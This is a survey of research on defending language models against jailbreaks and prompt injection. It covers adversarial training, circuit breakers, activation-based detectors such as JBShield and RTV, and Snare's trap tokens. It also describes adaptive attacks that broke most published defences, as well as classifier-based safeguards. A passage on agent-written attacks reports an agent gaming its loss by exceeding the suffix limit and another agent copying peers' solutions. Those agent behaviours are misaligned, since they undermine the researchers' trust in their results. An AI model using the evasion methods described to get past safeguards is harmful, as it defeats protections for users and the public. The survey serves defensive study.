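GCG is slow because it has to choose among whole tokens. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, 2024) avoids this by attacking the token embeddings during training. Embeddings are continuous, so the attack can follow the gradient directly. The altered embeddings usually match no real token, so a user could not send them, but training against them still made five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters substantially more resistant to GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR.

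It isn't obvious why continuous adversarial training should work against suffix attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a proof for a much simpler system, a linear version of the transformer (the usual design of language models) that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. In that system, a bound on the error under suffix attacks shrinks as the perturbations used in training grow. It is uncertain whether the same explanation applies to a full language model.

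Training on real tokens may also take less effort than it seems. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a result by Fu and colleagues that training against short suffixes protects against quadratically longer ones. If that holds in general, the suffix length needed in training grows only with the square root of the attack's length. The same paper describes MixAT, a 2025 method that adds some token attacks to training on embedding attacks, with a similar running time.

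Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the attack further inside the model. In latent adversarial training, the attacker changes the activations in the middle of the network. Let $f$ be the part of the model that turns a request $x$ into activations and $g$ the part that turns activations into a reply. The attacker looks for the small change $\delta$ that makes a harmful answer $\tilde y$ most likely:

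$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\bigl(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\bigr)$$

The training then adjusts the model to give a refusal $y$ despite that change, by minimising $\mathcal{L}(g(f(x)+\delta^{*}),y)$. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change small. Sheshadri and colleagues applied such changes at four layers, only to the prompt's tokens, and combined them with embedding attacks. Their training data consisted of harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals, with no GCG strings.

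Sheshadri and colleagues' results on Llama 3 8B give cleaner evidence than R2D2 that attacking a model during training helps, because they also tested refusal training without attacks. Refusal training alone reduced GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, and adding embedding and latent attacks reduced it to 0.9%. Adding the attacks also reduced PAIR's success rate from 14.3% to 3.3%. All these rates are probably too high, because they estimated that in some cases most of the successes counted by their StrongREJECT-based judge were mistakes.

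The training appeared to make the model only slightly less useful to ordinary users. The trained model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones in style, compared with 100% before. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama 2, the method used about one thirty-sixth of the GPU time R2D2 needed. However, Sheshadri and colleagues manually found some prompts that still jailbroke the trained Llama 3.

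### Circuit breakers

Adversarial training teaches a model to refuse, so an attack that gets past the refusal may face no other defence. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) instead targeted the activations that produce a harmful answer. They reasoned that these should be much the same whichever attack was used. If training disrupts them, the model can't complete the answer, and the developer doesn't need to foresee the attack.

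Their training compares the activations of the model being trained, $h_{\text{new}}$, with those of an unchanged copy, $h_{\text{old}}$. On harmful text $x_s$ and ordinary text $x_r$, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}}=\max\bigl(0,\cos(h_{\text{old}}(x_s),h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\bigr),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\|h_{\text{old}}(x_r)-h_{\text{new}}(x_r)\|$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In two dimensions, if the old activations were (3, 4) and the new ones are (4, −3), the cosine and the rerouting loss are both zero. The model can no longer use the old activations to build the answer, and it typically produces incoherent text or a refusal. The retain loss keeps activations on ordinary text as they were. The rerouting loss has more weight early in training, and the two losses have equal weight by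 the end.

The training data included no attack strings. An uncensored model wrote the harmful requests and answers, and the team removed any that were too similar to HarmBench. Because Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, they also trained it on harmful answers without the requests. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

Zou, Phan and colleagues compared the result on Mistral 7B with that on the R2D2 version of Mistral. The last row covers 500 harmless requests from real conversations with ChatGPT.

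| Test | Original Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| First words of a harmful answer supplied | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Attack on embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.0% | 10.6% | 3.4% |

R2D2 remained slightly better against GCG, the attack used in its training, and against harmful requests in other languages. Circuit breakers protected far better against the other three attacks in the table and caused fewer refusals. The third row shows most clearly that circuit breakers work differently from ordinary safety training, because they can still act after the answer has begun.

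On Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. This increase in refusals was larger than on Mistral, though Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6% of the same requests.

The argument that harmful activations don't depend on the attack has limits. When Zou, Phan and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, protection was strongest in that category and depended in other categories on how similar the harms were. Best-of-N later succeeded on about half of the requests to the Llama 3 version. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) cites an improved embedding attack that succeeded every time.

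### Reading harmfulness from activations

A service can also read the activations without changing them. Zou, Phan and colleagues used their circuit breaker data to train probes, small classifiers that estimate from the model's activations at each token whether the reply is harmful. If a probe flags any token, the software stops the reply and shows a refusal. The threshold was set so that about as many harmless requests failed as with circuit breakers. At that setting, the better type of probe reduced GCG's success rate to 14.6% on Mistral and 9.1% on Llama 3. Circuit breakers did slightly better on Mistral and clearly better on Llama 3. The attacks in this test were not designed to evade the probes.

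In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) looked for two signals at the end of the user's prompt. The "toxic concept" separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak concept" separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. For GCG prompts on Mistral 7B, the words most closely linked to the toxic concept included "caution" and "warning". This fits the evidence that a model can still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

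To find each concept's direction, JBShield pairs prompts from the two groups, subtracts their activations and takes the main direction of the differences. It uses 30 harmless prompts, 30 harmful ones and 30 jailbreaks of the relevant type. For a new prompt with activations $e$, it then calculates

$$s_t=\cos(e-\mu_{\text{harmless}},\,v_t),\qquad s_j=\cos(e-\mu_{\text{harmful}},\,v_j)$$

where the $\mu$ are the average activations of each group and $v_t$ and $v_j$ are the toxic and jailbreak directions. Each score comes from the layer that best separates its two groups. JBShield flags a prompt as a jailbreak only if both scores reach their thresholds. A plain harmful request should have a high $s_t$ but a low $s_j$, so JBShield leaves it for the model to refuse.

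JBShield caught between 82% and 99% of GCG prompts on the five models tested. Its false positive rate has to be estimated from the F1 scores that Zhang, Zhai and colleagues report, which combine the share of jailbreaks caught with the share of flagged prompts that were jailbreaks. For GCG, these scores imply that JBShield also flagged very roughly 3% of harmless prompts on Mistral and 9% on Llama 2. When harmless requests were placed inside AutoDAN's role-play templates, it flagged about 81% of them on both Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B, but under 10% on the other three models. Someone writing fiction with a chatbot might send similar prompts.

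When JBShield detects a jailbreak, it can also change the model's activations, adding the toxic direction and subtracting the jailbreak direction so that the model refuses on its own. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues ran GCG afresh against the defended models, then tried a version of GCG that they had adapted to the defence:

| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG against JBShield | Adapted GCG against JBShield |
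|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 36% | 14% |
| Vicuna 7B | 86% | 18% | 0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 78% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64% | 0% | 0% |

The adapted attack had an average success rate of 4%, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the attack was probably poorly adapted. On Mistral and Vicuna 7B it did worse than ordinary GCG, although an attack that uses knowledge of a defence should do at least as well as one that doesn't.

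### Breaking and rebuilding JBShield

In May 2026, Derya and Sunar retested JBShield on Llama 3 8B, where neither ordinary nor adapted GCG had succeeded in the original study. Ordinary GCG failed again. They then designed a search for suffixes that would both weaken the model's refusal and evade the detector. Its five versions averaged a 46.2% success rate against the detector. The best version reached 53.4%, or 30.7% when JBShield also adjusted the activations. These percentages exclude requests for which the search found no candidate suffix. Out of all 100 requests, the best version succeeded on 47 against the detector alone and 27 with the adjustment.

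More calibration data did not help. With 10 to 50 prompts per group, the success rate against the detector ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%, and was highest with 40 prompts. Derya and Sunar attribute this to JBShield's detection rule. JBShield requires both signals to flag a prompt, so an attack has to lower only one of them. The jailbreak signal stayed above its threshold for every suffix they found.

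Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), has no such rule. It measures how closely the activations match the refusal direction at three layers and at each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. It then asks whether these numbers look like those of an ordinary prompt, either harmless or harmful. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu)}$$

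where $f(x)$ is the list of 15 numbers, $\mu$ is a group's average and $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers vary together within that group. With only one number, this is the distance from the average in standard deviations. If harmless prompts averaged 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a prompt at zero would have a distance of 4. RTV flags a prompt that is too far from both groups. It doesn't need any jailbreaks for calibration, so it can detect types of attack that the defender has never seen.

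RTV caught all 164 of the prompts that Derya and Sunar had designed to evade JBShield when its threshold was meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, and 133 when it was meant to flag 1%. It did worse than JBShield against some older attacks, catching 88% of standard GCG prompts to JBShield's 98%, and 58% of PAIR prompts to JBShield's 77%. PAIR's prompts are readable, and their activations are close to those of harmless prompts. JBShield had the advantage of being calibrated on examples of each attack, which a real service might not have.

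Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. They argue that the attacker faces a conflict, because weakening the refusal moves the activations away from the pattern of harmless prompts. The few successes came fairly early in the search, which suggests that some requests are easier than others. But Derya and Sunar designed both the defence and the attacks on it, and they used only one model. A 5% false positive rate is also high for a service with many harmless users.

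### Snare's trap tokens

In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models so that an attacker's search for a suffix would tend to pick from 100 trap tokens that rarely occur in ordinary text. A suffix containing a trap token should either fail or be detectable.

If $\ell(S)$ is the attacker's loss for a suffix $S$, and $S'$ is the same suffix with one token replaced by a trap token, two of the training losses are

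$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{opt}}=\max\bigl(0,\ \ell(S')-\ell(S)+\gamma\bigr),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}=\max\bigl(0,\ \eta-\ell(S')\bigr)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{opt}}$ makes the attacker's loss lower on the trap version by a margin $\gamma$, while $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ keeps it above a floor $\eta$. Suppose $\gamma=1$, $\eta=5$, and a suffix has a loss of 8. A trap version with a loss of 6 satisfies both conditions. The search moves to it because its loss is lower, but the probability of the harmful opening is still only $e^{-6}$, or 0.25%. A third loss makes the gradient favour trap tokens. The fourth makes a harmless reply without refusal phrases more likely than a harmful one, so an attacker who stops at the first reply that isn't a refusal will often get nothing useful.

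A service can trace an attack by calculating the share of a prompt's tokens that are traps. Du and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it obtains a harmful answer and escapes this check. By that measure, GCG's success rate fell from 28% to zero on Qwen2.5 7B, from 7% to zero on Llama 3 8B and from 71% to 5% on Vicuna 13B. The average success rate across five suffix attacks and the three models fell from 53% to 1%.

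Without the check, 124 of 1,500 attempts (about 8%) still produced harmful answers. The check caught 109 of them (88%), but 91 of those came from a single attack designed for transfer between models. It caught only 18 of the other 33 successes, including four of the nine by GCG. Most of the protection therefore comes from making the search fail, and tracing is much less reliable than the overall rate suggests.

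Du and colleagues measured how often the check wrongly flagged harmless texts, not how often the models refused harmless requests. The false flag rate averaged 0.23% on Qwen and Llama and 4.95% on Vicuna, where the check had to match strings instead of tokens. MMLU scores fell by less than two points on Qwen and Llama and by about four on Vicuna.

An attacker who learns the trap tokens can avoid them, but in tests on Qwen, GCG never succeeded even when it excluded all 100 of them and ran for up to 4,000 steps. Removing any one of the four losses left GCG's success rate at 1% or less, so this protection doesn't seem to depend on any single part of the design. These adaptive tests covered only GCG on one model. The attack that combines a fixed template with random search was harder to stop on Qwen even without adaptation, and 5% of its attempts succeeded untraced.

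### Adjusting activations during the reply

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, describe a defence that requires no further training and no direction for harm or refusal. It monitors how widely the model spreads its attention while it writes. For attention weights $p_1,\dots,p_K$ over $K$ tokens, the measure is the normalised entropy

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log p_i$$

Equal weights on four tokens give an entropy of 1, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.12. TERM measures the entropy at the end of the prompt, then checks for a sustained rise above that level during the reply. If a suffix concentrates attention near the end of the prompt, as the hijacking studies suggest, it would lower the starting entropy and make a later rise easier to detect. Dang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

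TERM converts the rise into a control signal $C$ between 0 and 1 and uses it to scale what one layer adds to the activations:

$$h_{\text{out}}=h_{\text{in}}+\omega R,\qquad \omega=\max(-1,\,1-\beta C)$$

Here $R$ is the layer's normal contribution and $\beta$ sets the strength of the defence. With $\beta=2$, a signal of 0.25 halves the contribution, and a signal of 0.75 reverses it at half strength. Without the reversal, the average share of attacks that the defence stopped on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97% to 42%. When entropy was not compared with the prompt's own level, the model refused 78% of harmless requests.

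The harmless requests in these tests, from two sets called XSTest and OKTest, sound dangerous but are not.

| Model | GCG success, before | GCG success, with TERM | Harmless requests refused, before | Harmless requests refused, with TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 0% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10% | 8% | 13.7% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2% | 6% | 2.9% | 7.4% |

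TERM made the first three models refuse fewer harmless requests, whereas most defences make a model refuse more. Dang and colleagues found that TERM moved Llama's activations for GCG prompts towards the refusal direction and those for harmless XSTest prompts away from it. They don't fully explain why scaling a layer's own output should have opposite effects on the two groups. On Qwen3 14B, both rates got worse, so the method needs testing on each model before anyone relies on it. TERM slowed Llama only slightly, to 94.3% of its normal speed.

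None of the GCG attacks used to test TERM were designed to evade it. An adaptive attacker could search for suffixes that keep the entropy close to its starting level. Dang and colleagues leave that test for future work.

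## Defences tested by attackers who adapt (2024 to 2026)

Like TERM, many defences have met only attacks that somebody designed for a different target. Real attackers are free to use whatever works best against the defence in front of them. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks that someone could carry out, the success rate that matters for a defence $D$ is

$$\mathrm{ASR}^{*}(D)=\max_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\mathrm{ASR}(A,D)$$

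If five attacks on a defence succeed 0%, 0%, 1%, 2% and 90% of the time, their average success rate is about 19%, but attackers will settle on the fifth. A designer who tries only the first four will conclude that the defence stops nearly everything. Testing can therefore expose a weak defence but can't prove that a defence is strong, because the best attack may be one that nobody has tried.

### The precedent of image classifiers

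Defences for image classifiers failed repeatedly for this reason. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year. Seven of them made gradients useless to an attacker, for instance by changing the image at random before classifying it. Standard attacks follow the gradient, so they failed, but images that fooled the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly by using better estimates of the gradient.

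They also listed signs that an attack failed because it was weak. For example, random guessing succeeds where gradient search fails, or an attacker does worse with more access to the model. The weak adapted attack in JBShield's original test showed a similar sign.

Designers responded by running their own adaptive tests. Almost no image defences came with one in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then picked thirteen defences from leading conferences and got round all of them. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the designers' own. Some designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had minimised a loss that could reach its lowest value without the attack succeeding. By 2025, researchers had broken more than thirty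 published image defences, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

Adversarial training was the main defence that withstood adaptive attacks. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it still holds up in tests but scales poorly to large models. It also has the two problems that had worried Zou and colleagues: its protection is narrow, and it reduces accuracy.

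Language models are harder to test than image classifiers. An attacker on an image classifier could change each pixel only slightly, success meant a wrong label, and gradient search found inputs that fooled the classifier better than any person could. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a jailbreak attacker may send any text, harm has no formal definition, and searching over tokens is so inefficient that it comes close to random search. A failed automatic attack is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

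### A suffix search adapted to each model

In 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion showed in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* how much adaptation could strengthen a suffix attack. Their attack, which Boreiko and colleagues call PRS, combines a handwritten template with a suffix found by random search. It requires the model's token probabilities but no gradients. The attacker's work is to choose a template, sometimes for one particular model, and to restart the search when it gets stuck.

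GPT-4, acting as the judge, rated the attack successful on every request for many models, including Llama 2 with up to 70 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Token probabilities were not available for Claude models, but attacks on them also succeeded every time, either by reusing strings from attacks on other models or by writing the first words of the reply. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

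The list also included R2D2, the model trained against GCG strings. GCG succeeded on only 6% of requests to R2D2, and the new attack succeeded on 12% with its usual template. The team then found that R2D2 was unusually sensitive to prompts containing examples and changed the template, which raised the rate to 100%. As with adversarially trained image classifiers, R2D2's resistance did not extend to a different form of attack.

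The automatic judge and repeated restarts probably inflated the perfect scores somewhat. But judge errors would have to be very large to explain a rise from 12% to 100% on the same model.

### Twelve defences, most of them broken

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied the same principle to twelve published defences. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of the defences target prompt injection and only two target jailbreaks.

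The team used four kinds of attack and chose the ones it thought most likely to work on each defence. The first was GCG. In the second, a language model proposed attacks and learned from scores that depended on the defended model's token probabilities, with five tries per session and 32 sessions per item. In the third, a language model improved on earlier attempts for up to 800 queries, using the system's responses and, for detectors, their confidence scores. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. The table gives the results of the automatic attacks.

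| Defence | How it is meant to work | Aimed at | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Injection | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Injection | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Jailbreaks | 96% with GCG, 98% with the learning attacker |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts activations that lead to harmful answers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
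| StruQ | Trains the model on attack examples | Injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attack examples | Injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate detector | Injection | 90% to 94% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | Injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Injection | Bypassed in every case |
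| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so judge errors matter less here than in most studies. They warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because the tests used different tasks and models.

The most striking jailbreak result is for circuit breakers. On HarmBench, GCG had succeeded on 2.5% to 11.2% of requests in the original study, while the learning attacker succeeded on all requests. An attacker could evidently reach harmful answers by routes that the training had not disrupted, even though circuit breakers were designed to work against any attack.

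PIGuard's apparent partial success, at 71%, may be due in part to blocking too much. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, but stacking several of them did not stop adaptive attacks.

The results also depended on the model being defended. The figures for detectors come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded on 75% of the tasks without any defence and on between 47% and 81% with one. A standard set of fixed injections succeeded on none of these tasks, with or without a defence, so a static test would have found no weakness in GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise the search's success rates.

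### People, search and readable text

Nasr and colleagues compared people with automatic search on the 29 scenarios that both had attempted, all of them prompt injections. At least one participant succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the people because it sets a single run of the search against the combined successes of all the participants. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

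Other evidence favours automated attacks. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 participants on 30 challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. The two results are compatible if automation beats a typical person but a large group usually includes someone who thinks of an attack that the software misses. A defence open to the public has to withstand attacks from such people.

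The team used GCG against only one of the twelve defences, RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time. They nevertheless call current gradient methods unreliable for language models, because the number of possible texts is vast and a small change in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. They recommend attacks that work directly on text. Many of the successful inputs were readable, such as a notice about company policy or a request for help with a novel. Detectors could not flag these without also blocking many harmless messages.

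### AI agents that write better searches

Adapting an attack takes expert work, which is one reason designers often skip it. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated, since each defence required its own analysis. The first tests of AI agents supported this conclusion. In early 2025, the best agent tested by Carlini, Rando and colleagues broke only 21% of real image defences. Another agent broke 75% of a set of defences rewritten as teaching exercises but only 13% of the real ones, whose code was much messier.

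A year later, agents were doing useful research on suffix attacks. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents a library of more than 30 existing methods, their results and a program for testing new ones. An agent would read the results, write a new search algorithm, run it and repeat. It did not write attack strings itself. Most of the experiments used Claude Opus 4.6.

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe under a given policy. The agents developed their algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested the algorithms on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, one of the defences in the 2025 study. The attacker had to make it write a single chosen word instead of following the user's instruction. The agents had practised on three smaller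 models, looking for suffixes that make a model produce random sequences of tokens, and had never worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B or on prompt injection.

| Target | Number of test cases | Best earlier method | Best agent-written method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 40 | 47.5% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 50 | 82% | 100% |

The earlier methods in the second row had conventional automatic tuning, so better settings alone do not explain the agents' advantage there. In the first row, another agent reached 75% in a separate run with a rather different algorithm, which makes a lucky result less likely.

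These results show that earlier evaluations used weaker suffix searches than they could have. That weakness may have contributed to the low attack success rates reported for some defences under GCG. The results don't show that suffixes are now the best attack on a hosted chatbot, because all the methods need gradients, and therefore the model's weights. An attacker who gets a harmful request past a safety classifier must also get the main model to answer it.

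The agents produced little that was fundamentally new. Most of their progress came from combining published methods and adjusting settings, and an agent that started with only GCG did much worse. They also needed supervision. Late in one run, Claude began to lower its training loss in ways that did not help on new requests, such as lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and trying many random seeds. An agent running GPT-5.5 looked at another agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers then stopped the run and resumed it from an earlier point.

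*Claudini* proposes that any credible defence should at least survive attacks of this kind. This is a sensible minimum, since the code is public and a designer can run it without being an expert in attacks. It would not be enough alone, because the agents improved one family of attacks, and both R2D2 and circuit breakers had resisted suffix searches before failing against other kinds of attack.

### What a convincing test includes

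A designer must first state what the attacker knows and can see. Nasr and colleagues assume, as is usual in computer security, that the attacker knows the design. The attack success rate against MELON rose from 76% to 95% when the attacker could take its design into account.

When a detector guards a model, an attack succeeds only if the same prompt gets past the detector and makes the model comply. The search for prompts therefore needs a goal that rewards both. Derya and Sunar broke JBShield by choosing a better goal for the search, after its designers' own adapted attack had failed.

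Their replacement, RTV, held up well against their own adaptive attacks. However, they mention work by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers got past similar detectors that checked thousands of activation values, and they don't claim that the number of values RTV checks makes it safe. An attack by an independent team would be much better evidence, because designers may overlook the same weakness in both the defence and the test.

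When an attack fails, evaluators should check that it works well on the undefended model and that its success rate rises with its budget. Otherwise, the attack may be faulty. They should also check successes, preferably by hand. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, the learning attacker earned high scores by repeating a string many times, but those scores did not measure the defence's strength. Alongside the attack results, evaluators should report how often the defended system fails at ordinary tasks, or a detector like PIGuard will look better than it is.

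Finally, people should try to break the defence. Nasr and colleagues advise academics who design defences to spend some time attacking their own work, then release it in a form others can easily test. They want companies to give human testers full details of the defences. Such testing is harder for commercial systems. Rando and colleagues note that these systems may change without notice, so that another team can't repeat a test on the same version.

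### Unlimited attackers and practical risk

Few real attackers have the skill, time or hardware of a research team, which is one objection to these tests. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume large resources because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that some real protection depends on how much computation an attack needs, as in cryptography, where breaking a good cipher would take more than anyone has. But they don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break it in a day.

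Between those extremes, a defence can still make attacks take many more tries. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker needs $1/p$ tries on average. In the competition's test of MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the defence and 0.4% with it. That raises the average from 9 tries to 250, which would discourage many casual attackers even though the defence counts as broken. MELON did not help on GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, where 1.9% of submissions succeeded without it and 2.4% with it. These rates are averages over people of very different skill, so an expert might need far fewer tries.

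The computation needed to find an attack matters less once the attack is public because, as Boreiko and colleagues point out, looking up a ready-made jailbreak takes none. Making attacks harder to find therefore protects a service mainly against attacks that have to be new each time, or for as long as the service can block copies of known ones.

Researchers have begun to report the resources an attack uses along with its success rate. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) found that PAIR achieved a high success rate but used far more tokens per query than some attacks with competitive results. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes counting every arithmetic operation in an attack, including those of the target, the judge and any helper model, because this number doesn't depend on the hardware. *Fair ASR* (2026) instead compares attacks by the number of calls to the target, arguing that a single total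 of operations mixes resources that limit attackers in different ways, and that outsiders usually can't calculate it for closed models.

Ranking attacks by calls to the target instead of total computation can reverse their order. Finding a GCG suffix on an open model takes a long search, but if the suffix transfers, the attacker needs only one call to the closed target, the fewest possible. For a hosted service, calls are probably the better measure, since each one gives the service a chance to notice the attacker. For a model with public weights, only computation limits the attacker.

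How much the worst case matters also depends on the harm. If a defence stops 99% of attempts to write fraudulent emails, it prevents most of the damage. The same rate is much less reassuring for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, where one success may be enough. Rando and colleagues accept that layered and partly secret defences have protected users, and that newer models may be harder to attack on average. But they doubt that worst-case security has improved much, and they worry that secrecy keeps outsiders from finding out whether it has.

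## Attacks on deployed systems (2025 to December 2026)

By 2025, refusals had failed in so many tests that leading AI companies no longer relied on them alone for the most dangerous subjects. They added safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that check users' messages or the chatbot's replies and block those they classify as harmful. The companies also monitor accounts for signs of repeated attacks. An attacker must therefore get past several systems without being able to inspect any of them.

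The companies worry most about universal jailbreaks. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), this is because an untrained person who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need detailed answers to many questions in a row, and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. Suppose the work has ten steps and a jailbreak gets a detailed answer at each step with a probability of 60%, roughly what the paper's most successful tester achieved. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, whereas a jailbreak that works every time would get them all.

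### Classifiers trained from written rules

Sharma and colleagues work at Anthropic, which trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. Training has four steps:

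1. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software translates and paraphrases these texts and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
4. The classifiers learn from all of this, together with a large set of ordinary harmless messages.

If a new danger or type of attack appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new training data.

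In the 2025 design, an input classifier checks the user's message and an output classifier checks the reply while the main model is writing it. At each token $\tau$, the output classifier estimates the probability $p_\tau$ that the complete reply will be harmful. The service stops the reply as soon as one estimate exceeds a threshold $\theta$, so a reply of $T$ tokens gets through only if

$$\max_{\tau\le T}\,p_\tau\le\theta$$

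A harmless reply gets cut off if the estimate at any token reaches the threshold. Sharma and colleagues therefore start training on the separate estimates, which makes learning stable, and gradually switch to the running maximum.

Checking the reply is especially useful against adversarial suffixes. A suffix may cause an input classifier to mislabel the message, but the reply normally doesn't contain the suffix. Sharma and colleagues list GCG among the attacks that their output classifier helps to stop. Their input classifier learns to block messages that ask for an encoded reply.

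### The tests of 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to find flaws, it offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that could get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. They submitted 113 reports, but no reported jailbreak got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it impractical as a product.

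Many of the best-scoring attempts exploited the grading more than any weakness in the classifiers, for instance by getting very long answers that happened to contain the expected terms. The test also exposed a software error that testing the classifier alone would have missed. The error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged a reply.

Sharma and colleagues then built a version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. Of 10,000 automatically generated attack prompts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals, about 19 in 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant.

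In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another had found a borderline one.

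Attacking the demonstration was in some ways easier than attacking a real service. Participants learned from an automatic grader when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a real service, it could have investigated persistent attackers and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

### A cheaper successor

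Further testing revealed attacks that disguised harmful content so that neither the message nor the reply looked dangerous when read separately. The disguises also reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in another. The difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

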